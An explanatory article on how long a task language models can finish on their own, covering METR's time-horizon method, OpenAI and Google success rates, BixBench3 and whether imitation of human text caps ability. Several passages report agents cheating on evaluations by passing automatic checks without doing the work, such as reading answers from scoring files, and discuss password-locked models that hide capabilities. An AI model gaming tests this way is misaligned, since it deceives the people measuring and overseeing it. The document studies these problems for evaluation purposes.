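# Human-level and slightly superhuman performance by language models on long serial tasks

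## What long serial tasks are, and what it means to exceed humans at them

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers have built these models into systems that write software, run experiments and draft mathematical proofs, and forecasts of AI progress now depend largely on how long a task such systems can complete on their own. Research is especially demanding because its steps depend on one another, so an early mistake can spoil work done days later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that these systems often seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single one.

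### How a language model does a piece of work

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The model answers a question one token at a time, adding each token to its input before predicting the next. This lets it work through a problem in writing before giving an answer, and researchers call this intermediate text its *chain of thought*. The *context window* is the amount of text the model can read at once. Once text drops out of the window, the model can't use it unless something puts it back.

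That something is usually the *scaffold*, ordinary software around the model. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, pastes the output into the context window and prompts the model for its next step. The scaffold may also keep a file of notes. A model and scaffold working towards a goal in this loop make up an *agent*. A *verifier* decides whether the output is correct, and may be a program that runs tests, a person, or another model. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while working on a problem, as opposed to during training. More of it allows longer chains of thought, or several attempts from which a verifier can choose.

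### Serial and parallel work

Suppose a machine-learning researcher has two weeks, or ten eight-hour working days, to find out whether removing duplicate documents from a small model's training text makes the model better at arithmetic.

| Days | Step | Must wait for | Can run side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Read twenty papers | Nothing | The papers, among several readers |
| 3 | Form a hypothesis | The reading | Very little |
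| 4–6 | Write the code, train twelve small models | The hypothesis | The twelve training runs, on separate machines |
| 7 | Interpret the results | The finished runs | Very little |
| 8–9 | Revise the hypothesis, run a second experiment | The interpretation | The new training runs |
| 10 | Interpret again and write up | The second experiment | Very little |

The study is a serial task because most of its steps cannot begin until the step in the row above has finished. Helpers would be useful on the first two days but would have little to do after that. Amdahl's law, an old result from computer design, gives the speed-up from adding workers. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, and *n* workers split the rest evenly, the speed-up is 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*), which never exceeds 1/*s* however large *n* becomes. If helpers can share only the sixteen hours of reading, *s* is 64/80,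 or 0.8, and a thousand helpers cannot make the study more than 1.25 times as fast. A worker who does every step twice as fast would finish in half the time, apart from the hours spent waiting for the machines.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may together take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. METR applies a similar rule when it chooses test tasks. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only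 to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

How serial a task is depends partly on how one does it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formal argument concerns the general case, that many particular instances may have parallel solutions, and that an approximate answer computed in parallel is sometimes good enough. Some research can also be done in parallel. Rather than wait for day 7, our researcher could test four rival hypotheses on day 4 and discard three, which uses four times the computing but saves several days. This works only if somebody can list the likely revisions in advance, and in research the revision that matters is often one nobody anticipated.

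### Three measures of length

The two-week study takes 80 hours of *human working time*. The same scale is used for a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon depends on who does the timing and, more importantly, on who is timed. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. These people start without context, like a new hire, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate the time an expert needs. Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts built on such figures, reports an estimate that a specialist in the exact field could be up to ten times faster, though he does not dispute that METR knew of the gap (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026).

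A second measure is the *number of dependent steps*, the length of the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. The table shows six steps, but there would be hundreds if we counted every code edit and every test that follows it, so the number means little unless we also say what counts as a step. A task can also take a long time without having many dependent steps. Labelling photographs for 80 hours takes as long as the study, but each photograph can be labelled independently.

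Length can also be measured by the *hours or tokens a model spends*. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, writing code in one go and looking less up. A time horizon of sixteen hours therefore does not mean that the agent runs unattended for sixteen hours, as people often assume. Totals of machine time indicate effort, but they can overstate how long a chain of work any one agent sustained, because they add together agents running side by side. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one "agent workday", and according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press account of the company's figures, its use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. A single agent can complete at most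 three such workdays in 24 hours, so the 5.7 must include agents working in parallel. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

### Human-level for a given length of time

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replaces the usual single threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a scale based on time. A system is a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia. A one-hour AGI does problem sets and writes short articles, and a one-day AGI runs scientific experiments and reviews papers. A one-month AGI makes novel discoveries and supervises large projects. The two-week study falls between the one-day and one-month levels.

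The scale more or less stops at a year. Ngo argues that longer projects almost always break into subtasks that do not require knowledge of the whole. That conclusion may be hasty. METR (2026) points out that its own test tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months requires collaboration. An AI with a measured horizon of three years might not be able to replace a person on a three-year project.

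"Most cognitive tasks" is the weaker part of the definition, since a model can match humans on long tasks in one kind of work and only on very short ones in another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve finished models to users. Monitoring and launching both fall within days 4 to 6 of the running example. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cautions that an hour-long horizon in software is measured at a 50% success rate, and that many real tasks shorter than an hour still need humans. It is therefore safer to call a model human-level at a particular kind of task. A model is *human-level* on a task of length *t* if it does about as well as a skilled human who has time *t* for it.

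### Exceeding humans

A model might exceed humans by reaching *the same quality sooner or cheaper*, for example by finishing the two-week study in three days with conclusions no better than the researcher's. Evidence for this sense is the easiest to collect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, with the help of one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had a model, so the pilot doesn't show how either group would compare with a human working alone. Cost has to be measured separately. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026,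 and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

*Better quality in equal time* is a stronger claim. Here the agent also takes two weeks, but its study is better than the best human's, for example because it rules out an explanation that the human missed. A pass/fail test can't measure the difference, because both studies pass. The studies have to be graded by someone who can recognise work better than their own.

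The remaining sense of exceeding humans is reaching *a result no human has reached*. Such a result counts when capable people have tried for it and failed. Novelty alone is easy to achieve, since the twelve training runs in the example would yield twelve numbers that nobody had seen before. One candidate is reported second-hand in *AI #196* (2026), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He says that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He also says that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Even if the account is entirely correct, it credits a human and a model together.

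Ngo's notation helps specify how far a system exceeds humans. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* humans who work together for time *t*, and Ngo reserves "superintelligence" for roughly one year and eight billion people. *Slightly superhuman* performance is near *n* = 1. The system does better than the best humans given the same time, but humans with more time could match or check its work. On a purely serial task, increasing *n* makes the standard only slightly harder to beat, because a group can do little that its best member could not do alone. Ngo also expects the first system that is human-level at tasks of length 100*t* to be far better than any human at tasks of length *t*. By that estimate, a system that reached human level on projects of nearly four years would already be far better than any human at a two-week study.

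### Absent, or not yet elicited

Suppose an agent does well until day 8, then gets results that contradict its hypothesis and runs the same experiment again. It may be unable to think of a better hypothesis, which might take a new model to fix. Or its notes from day 3 may have dropped out of the context window, which an engineer could fix in an afternoon, or it may have run out of tokens. The failure is ambiguous until someone has properly done *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show a capability through prompts, further training, tools or more computation.

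*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes a model that *exhibits* a capability, by giving good answers across representative inputs, from one that *possesses* it, by doing so under at least one reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the skill. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since there may always be a better prompt that no one has found.

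They also trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless a password appeared in the prompt, so that they knew what ability was hidden, and then tried to recover it without the password. On tasks with long written answers, further training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. These were small models with abilities hidden on purpose, so recovery may not be as easy when failures arise naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the method may be unreliable when the hidden ability exceeds that of the human demonstrators, as it would in the slightly superhuman case.

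*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that, given one blog post by a man and one by a woman, pretrained models are far better than people at picking the man's. Neither prompts with weak human labels nor commercial post-training (the further training that turns a pretrained model into a product) fully drew out this ability. In another test, the experimenters privately preferred poems that mention the sun. Their method, which learns without human labels, did no better than chance at predicting this preference because the models had no such concept of a good poem.

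For agents, the scaffold matters as much as the prompt. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) argues that published scores reflect both the model's ability and what its scaffold lets it do, and that forecasts based on those scores do too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation set-up as a claim about a test configuration. More computation can also change the result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets, compressed their earlier text to free up room and let them resubmit answers, yet still calls its results a conservative lower bound. Average performance is useful for deciding whether to rely on an agent in the near term. For early warning, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for using the best case, because what an agent manages today only under favourable conditions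 may soon be common.

Forecasts of AI-driven research depend heavily on whether models lack the judgment to choose and revise hypotheses, or have it but are held back by present scaffolds. If they lack it, they will need new training before they can go from assistants to independent researchers. If the scaffolds are the problem, that change could come quickly and without a new model. METR spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company's benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with humans in control and the models serving largely as assistants. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment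 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. This trend is not conclusive, because better models, scaffolds and instructions could each have contributed. According to iXBT, the company also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

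## How long a task models can now finish

OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for tasks of one length at one company. METR's time horizon summarizes a model's results on tasks of many lengths in a single figure, which had reached about forty hours by November 2026. An agent with that horizon should complete roughly four in five tasks that take a person three hours, yet OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the tasks of about that length. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what counts as a task and which people the agents are compared with.

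### From human times to a horizon

METR first times paid professionals on each task, giving them the same instructions and tools as the agent. The original paper, by Kwa and colleagues (2025), drew on two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and added 66 shorter ones. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. One of the longer tasks, which takes a programmer about eight hours, is to rewrite parts of a Python tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs faster, using a graphics processor. Human time is a useful scale because, as METR found in March 2025, the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would complete it.

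METR then tests the model as an agent. It uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures before moving on to a larger test set. It runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on tokens and time, for a total of about a thousand runs. Software searches the runs for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones and rescore them where necessary.

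The last step is to fit a curve. Let *t* be the time a task takes a human and *p* the probability that the agent completes it. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of *t*, which we can write as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer depends on *k*. The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, are (*h*/*t*)^*k*. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*).

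Suppose an agent succeeds in 89% of its attempts at four-minute tasks, 67% at one-hour tasks and 33% at sixteen-hour tasks. Its odds of success are about 8 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 2. The odds fall by a factor of four each time the task becomes roughly sixteen times longer, so *k* is 0.5. The agent attempted no tasks at its 50% or 80% horizon, so both are interpolated on a logarithmic scale of task length. The odds reach 1 to 1 halfway between one hour and sixteen hours, so the 50% horizon is four hours. They reach 4 to 1 halfway between four minutes and one hour, so the 80% horizon is about fifteen minutes.

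Real models show a similar distance between the two horizons. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures correspond to a *k* of about 0.58. Anyone who relies on an agent without checking its work would care more about the 80% figure, and would probably want one for 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

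A model's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a human therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model, and a second attempt would not help on many tasks near the horizon.

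### From minutes to a working week

GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take one about thirty seconds, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The table covers later models. Its first four rows come from the larger task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee, and the result for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The last row is third-hand, since Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays it from the news outlet The Information.

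| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
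| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | Too noisy to rely on |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | Not given in Faisal's account |

In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake, so its current measurements differ somewhat from the January ones. The overall rise is far too large for such corrections to matter, since even the bottom of GPT-5's interval is about seventeen times the top of GPT-4's.

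The horizon's doubling time is less certain. On the January suite, METR estimates it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old suite gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Progress seems to have sped up, but some of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that it is now measuring a slightly different quantity.

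At the same time, METR changed the scaffold, the software that runs its evaluations, and compared the old and new versions on identical tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new scaffold, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly better with the old one. METR attributes most of the overall revision to the tasks and to chance.

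The 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the measurements to harder tasks. The new suite has tasks that should take humans far longer than any in the original, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Faisal gives the two headline results from The Information: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

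These two figures fit the earlier series reasonably well. The horizon rose from twelve hours in February to forty in September, which is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. This is only a rough check, because the two horizons come from different task suites and the February figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The forty-hour figure is also for tasks whose results METR can check, and models did much worse on the tasks that METR added to test judgment.

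### Few long tasks, estimated times and cheating

Measuring a horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The hardest tasks in the January suite take people about thirty hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them, so METR had few tasks hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability. This is why the interval in the table reaches 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an earlier estimate for the model from about fourteen and a half hours to eight or twenty. METR now labels every measurement above sixteen hours on the January suite as unreliable.

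Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those. It relies on estimates for the other 26. If an estimator thinks a twenty-hour task would take forty, a model that completes it is credited with a forty-hour task. If the same bias affects most of the long tasks, the horizon comes out too long by about the same factor. The November suite still has this problem because its human times are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal.

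Better timings would be expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to do it, since many would have to leave their jobs. A single timing would also be unreliable, because skilled people differ in speed and some never finish. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that half the testers fail can look shorter than it would be for a typical professional. This lowers the estimated horizon, while the testers' unfamiliarity with the work raises it.

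When a suite has few long tasks, a narrow skill can also be mistaken for a general one. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, counts only six samples between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained a model on such contests could lengthen its measured horizon without making it better at other work. The larger January suite makes this harder, but it still has only 31 long tasks.

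Cheating has an even larger effect. In the worked example above, suppose the agent made 24 attempts at the sixteen-hour tasks and succeeded in eight. Suppose also that in four of the other 16 attempts, it passed the automatic check without doing the work, perhaps by finding the expected answer in the scoring files. If METR counted those four as failures, the horizon would stay at four hours. Leaving them out would raise the success rate from 33% to 40% and the horizon to about six hours. Counting them as successes would raise the horizon to about twelve hours.

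In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could finish tasks of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated. Only the lowest estimate falls within the range that METR considers reliable. The other two are well beyond the longest task in the test suite, so they depend more on the shape of the fitted curve than on what the model did.

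When a model reads the answer from a file, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so no counting rule can fully fix this problem. Counting the run as a failure gives a cautious figure for what the agent will reliably do when asked. That figure may be too low for someone worried about what the model could do under better instructions.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

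Records of everyday work avoid some of these problems because nobody has to invent the tasks. In OpenAI's November figures, the unaided success rate on tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

Success rates vary by activity at least as much as by task length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions but only 29% of the time at building environments for training and testing models. A researcher could therefore hand over much of a project's monitoring and explaining but would still have to do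 much of the engineering.

We can use METR's formula to convert OpenAI's rates roughly into a time horizon. If we treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, the 50% horizon is about 51 minutes for the March rates and 2.2 hours for the October rates. By this calculation the horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. But the October horizon is much shorter, about one-eighteenth of a forty-hour horizon.

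The same two curves reach 80% success at task lengths of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which would be hardly any progress. These estimates are less reliable, because they extend a line through two points to tasks far shorter than either. The pattern is still plausible, since agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing a fairly steady share of short ones for reasons that have little to do with length.

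In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses the companies' own charts to reach similar 80% horizons, an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so its match with the unadjusted 16 minutes above is partly coincidence. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. That chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

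Naam then compares these numbers with what METR's benchmark would predict for the same companies' models. The predictions are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies predicted 80% horizons of about nine hours and six hours. METR didn't measure either horizon; Naam derives them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is fifteen times OpenAI's sixteen minutes. The gap is large either way, but about half of Naam's multiple for OpenAI depends on extrapolating from the index.

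Human help further complicates the comparison with METR's agents, which get none. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The count doesn't distinguish between a one-sentence correction to a file path and the idea that made the task possible.

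Agents that can finish only short tasks on their own can still be very useful to people who are available to help them. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. These trades were hypothetical, and few people would make them lightly in practice, but the answers suggest that the agents' failures don't use up most of the time their successes save.

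### What could explain the gap

The choice of human baseline could explain much of the gap. METR's forty hours is the time a capable newcomer would need. OpenAI's estimates may assume someone like its own researchers, who know the code and would finish the same work sooner. If specialists are ten times as fast as newcomers, which Naam cites as an upper estimate, forty hours become four, less than twice the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's rates imply. If they are only three times as fast, a sixfold gap remains.

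Ambiguous and impossible requests also lower the measured horizons, the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If a fifth of all requests cannot be completed as written, no agent can exceed 80% success at any length, so its 80% horizon is effectively zero however capable it is. Removing that fifth from OpenAI's October figures would raise the success rates to about 58% and 44%, and the 50% horizon to about four hours. Together with a tenfold difference in baseline, this would close the gap. Both assumptions are generous, and Naam reports that his own allowance for bad requests does little to change his conclusions. Still, the calculation suggests that an 80% horizon in real work, which he gives the most weight, depends as much on the requests as on the models.

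OpenAI's 46% would be easier to interpret with a comparable human success rate. Researchers also misunderstand requests, abandon tasks and hand in work that someone else has to redo, and 46% would be much closer to human performance if they succeeded 60% of the time than if they succeeded 95% of the time. METR's method also lacks a human success rate, because it uses successful people to set the time and then scores only the agent on whether it succeeds. Strictly speaking, neither measure tests whether a model is human-level.

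METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, since each is self-contained, states what counts as success and can be scored by a program. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its own suite, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. A change to a program can pass every test and still be unusable because it breaks the conventions of the surrounding code. These findings are stronger evidence than the comparison with OpenAI, because METR's people, models and tasks stayed largely the same and only the messiness or the scoring changed. The differences between activities at OpenAI suggest the same thing, since monitoring a training run has a fairly clear goal, whereas code for serving models has to fit into a large system that many people depend on.

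Errors in OpenAI's classification seem less likely to account for much. Both the length and the outcome of each task are estimates, and a model that classifies records of work may misread them, for instance by counting an abandoned session as a failure when the researcher already had what they wanted. But the errors would have to be very large. An agent with a forty-hour horizon and the slope of Opus 4.5 should succeed at about 82% of two-to-four-hour tasks. If that were the true rate, the classifier could produce an estimate of 46% only by missing 44% of all successes and never mistaking a failure for a success. It surely does mistake some failures for successes, since TechRadar reports that work agents have apparently completed can contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct.

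Changes in which tasks researchers delegate affect the trend more than the level. People tend to give a better assistant harder work. Harder tasks of the same length would hold the success rate down, so progress at OpenAI may have been faster than the five-month doubling suggests. Progress could also have been slower, if researchers have learned which tasks their agents do well and now delegate more of those.

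The best-supported explanations are the choice of human baseline and the messiness of the tasks, which together could account for most of the difference even if all the measurements were sound. OpenAI's two hours is the more relevant number for a long chain of research inside a laboratory, where tasks are messy and experts are available. An outsider who needs a well-specified program and has no expert available can reasonably expect a figure closer to METR's.

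### Whole studies in computational biology

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons differ widely between fields. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) gave 13 models 20 tasks in computational biology that come closer to research itself, since each is the analysis for an entire published study. The agent receives the study's raw data, 67 gigabytes on average, along with a research objective and a general plan of analysis. It has to build a working pipeline and produce between 4 and 14 output files, such as a table of genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. A program compares each file with the published study's version, and the score is the share of files that the agent reproduced faithfully.

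GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with an average of 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.47 and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.46 each. An average attempt lasted 6.8 hours, processed 102 million tokens and cost $43, and the largest ran for 24 hours and cost $525. These times include a lot of waiting for programs to finish when the datasets are large. They are machine times and can't be placed on METR's scale, because Koch did not time biologists on the same work.

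BixBench3 records how the steps depend on one another. Of the 138 files, 56 come straight from the raw data, 44 need a second stage of analysis and 38 need three or more. Across all models, files that come straight from the raw data scored 0.30 on average, and those that need three or more stages scored 0.24. This decline is surprisingly small, since fewer than 3% of the third-stage files would be right if every stage had an independent 30% chance of success. Success therefore seems to cluster by model and task, so that an agent that gets the early stages right usually gets the later ones right.

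Koch also had a separate language model look for the causes of failure in each run. Stopping too early and repeatedly retrying the same failed step were each about twice as common in the worst quarter of runs as in all runs. Among the 65 best runs, only one stopped too early and none got stuck in a loop. Weak agents often failed to keep going, which a better scaffold might partly fix. The strongest models mostly kept going but still reproduced only about half of the results. They did worst on the largest datasets and in certain fields, such as neuroscience and cell biology.

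The strict grading probably makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are. An agent can lose points for using a valid alternative method or because the published file was itself wrong, and a competent biologist who repeated the analysis would sometimes lose points for these reasons too. But the agents receive a plan of analysis, which removes a large part of the scientist's work. In the two-week study of duplicate documents, BixBench3 would correspond to days 4 to 7, with the hypothesis already written down and no second experiment to design.

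## Whether training on human text stops at human level

Like BixBench3, pretraining rewards a model for matching what people have already produced. The model is not rewarded for being right where the human author was wrong. If models learn to do research this way, they might stop improving at about the level of the researchers they imitate.

Such a limit would apply only to pretraining. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task even if its method isn't one a person would use, so finished systems could still exceed the limit. But the lower the limit, the more of any superhuman ability would have to come from reinforcement learning, which works best when results are easy to check, and research results often aren't.

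### The argument for a ceiling

Training on human text may bring a language model close to human level quickly and then yield little further improvement. The model learns to explain physics by predicting how people explain physics. As its predictions improve, its explanations should become more like a good physicist's, and after that it has little left to learn from the text. Chess programs, which people often cite to argue that nothing is special about the human level and that a technology approaching it quickly will soon pass it, improve by winning games, and there are always better ways to win. On this view, it is a mistake to extrapolate the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into the far superhuman range. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (FOOM is slang for runaway self-improvement) likewise predicts that a very large model trained on human text will simulate human writing extremely accurately,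 but not the writing of superhumans. It also predicts that attempts to change this will be slow.

The argument applies only to skills a model copies from people. It does not limit how well training finds patterns. For example, a model trained on weather station readings could predict the next reading better than any forecaster. The argument also does not rule out models that exceed humans in breadth and speed. A system with an ordinary expert's knowledge of every field, working a hundred times as fast, could change research a great deal even if humans could have written every paper it produced.

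Go provides a cleaner version of the question, which is whether a model trained only on human games from before 2014 could beat AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. People who think human data limits a model to about human level expect it to play like the people in its data, perhaps slightly better than the best of them, because it is trained to predict which move a person would choose. Their opponents reply that each player understands some things that others don't, and that a model has to learn what all of them knew to predict them all. With enough games, a little further training to elicit that knowledge might let the model use all of it at once. The two predictions are compatible if the first describes how the model plays by default and the second describes what it can do after elicitation. Even the second gives no reason to expect the model to play as well as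 AlphaZero, which used ideas that weren't in any human games.

### How long a model can pass as human

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu calculate how closely a model would have to imitate people to do their work. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that if an expert judge cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the human. A model can also be competent without resembling a human, as a Go program can play superbly without playing like a person. Other approaches may need less computation than imitation, so the method gives an upper bound on the amount needed to reach human level.

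The calculation starts from the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the *nat*, and a model that gave the right token a probability of one half would lose 0.69 nats. A *scaling law* published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 relates the average loss *L* to the number of adjustable values in the model, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

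*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms, which make up the *reducible* loss, shrink towards zero. This leaves *E*, the *irreducible* loss, which came out at 1.69 nats per token. It is supposed to reflect the unpredictability of human text, since a writer could often have chosen a different word.

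If that interpretation is right, the reducible loss also measures how easily one can tell the model from a human. Suppose an ideal judge knows the probability of each token under both. For each token, the judge adds ln(*p*/*q*) to the log odds that a human wrote the text, where *p* is the human probability and *q* is the model's. When a human did write the text, the judge adds an average of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions per token, which equals the total loss minus the entropy (the unpredictability) of human text. The reducible loss is therefore the average evidence the judge gets from each token of human text.

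Suppose the reducible loss is 0.001 nats per token. The judge starts from even odds and needs to reach odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% certain. The natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94, so the judge needs about 2.94/0.001, or roughly 2,900 tokens. The evidence fluctuates, and about one time in twenty the judge stops at the wrong answer. Allowing for this lowers the average to about 2,650 tokens. Halving the reducible loss would double the number of tokens.

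A human judge needs more text than an ideal one. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this by dividing the evidence from each token by a *slowdown factor*, *s*:

log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + log(evidence)/*s*

A judge may also notice only a fraction 1/*s* of the evidence. If *s* is 10, the judge in the example needs about 29,000 tokens. That is about five scientific papers at the average length of 5,600 tokens assumed in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. Barnett and Besiroglu call the number of tokens the judge needs the model's *k-performance*. When the k-performance exceeds the length of a paper, the judge will usually finish the paper without being sure who wrote it.

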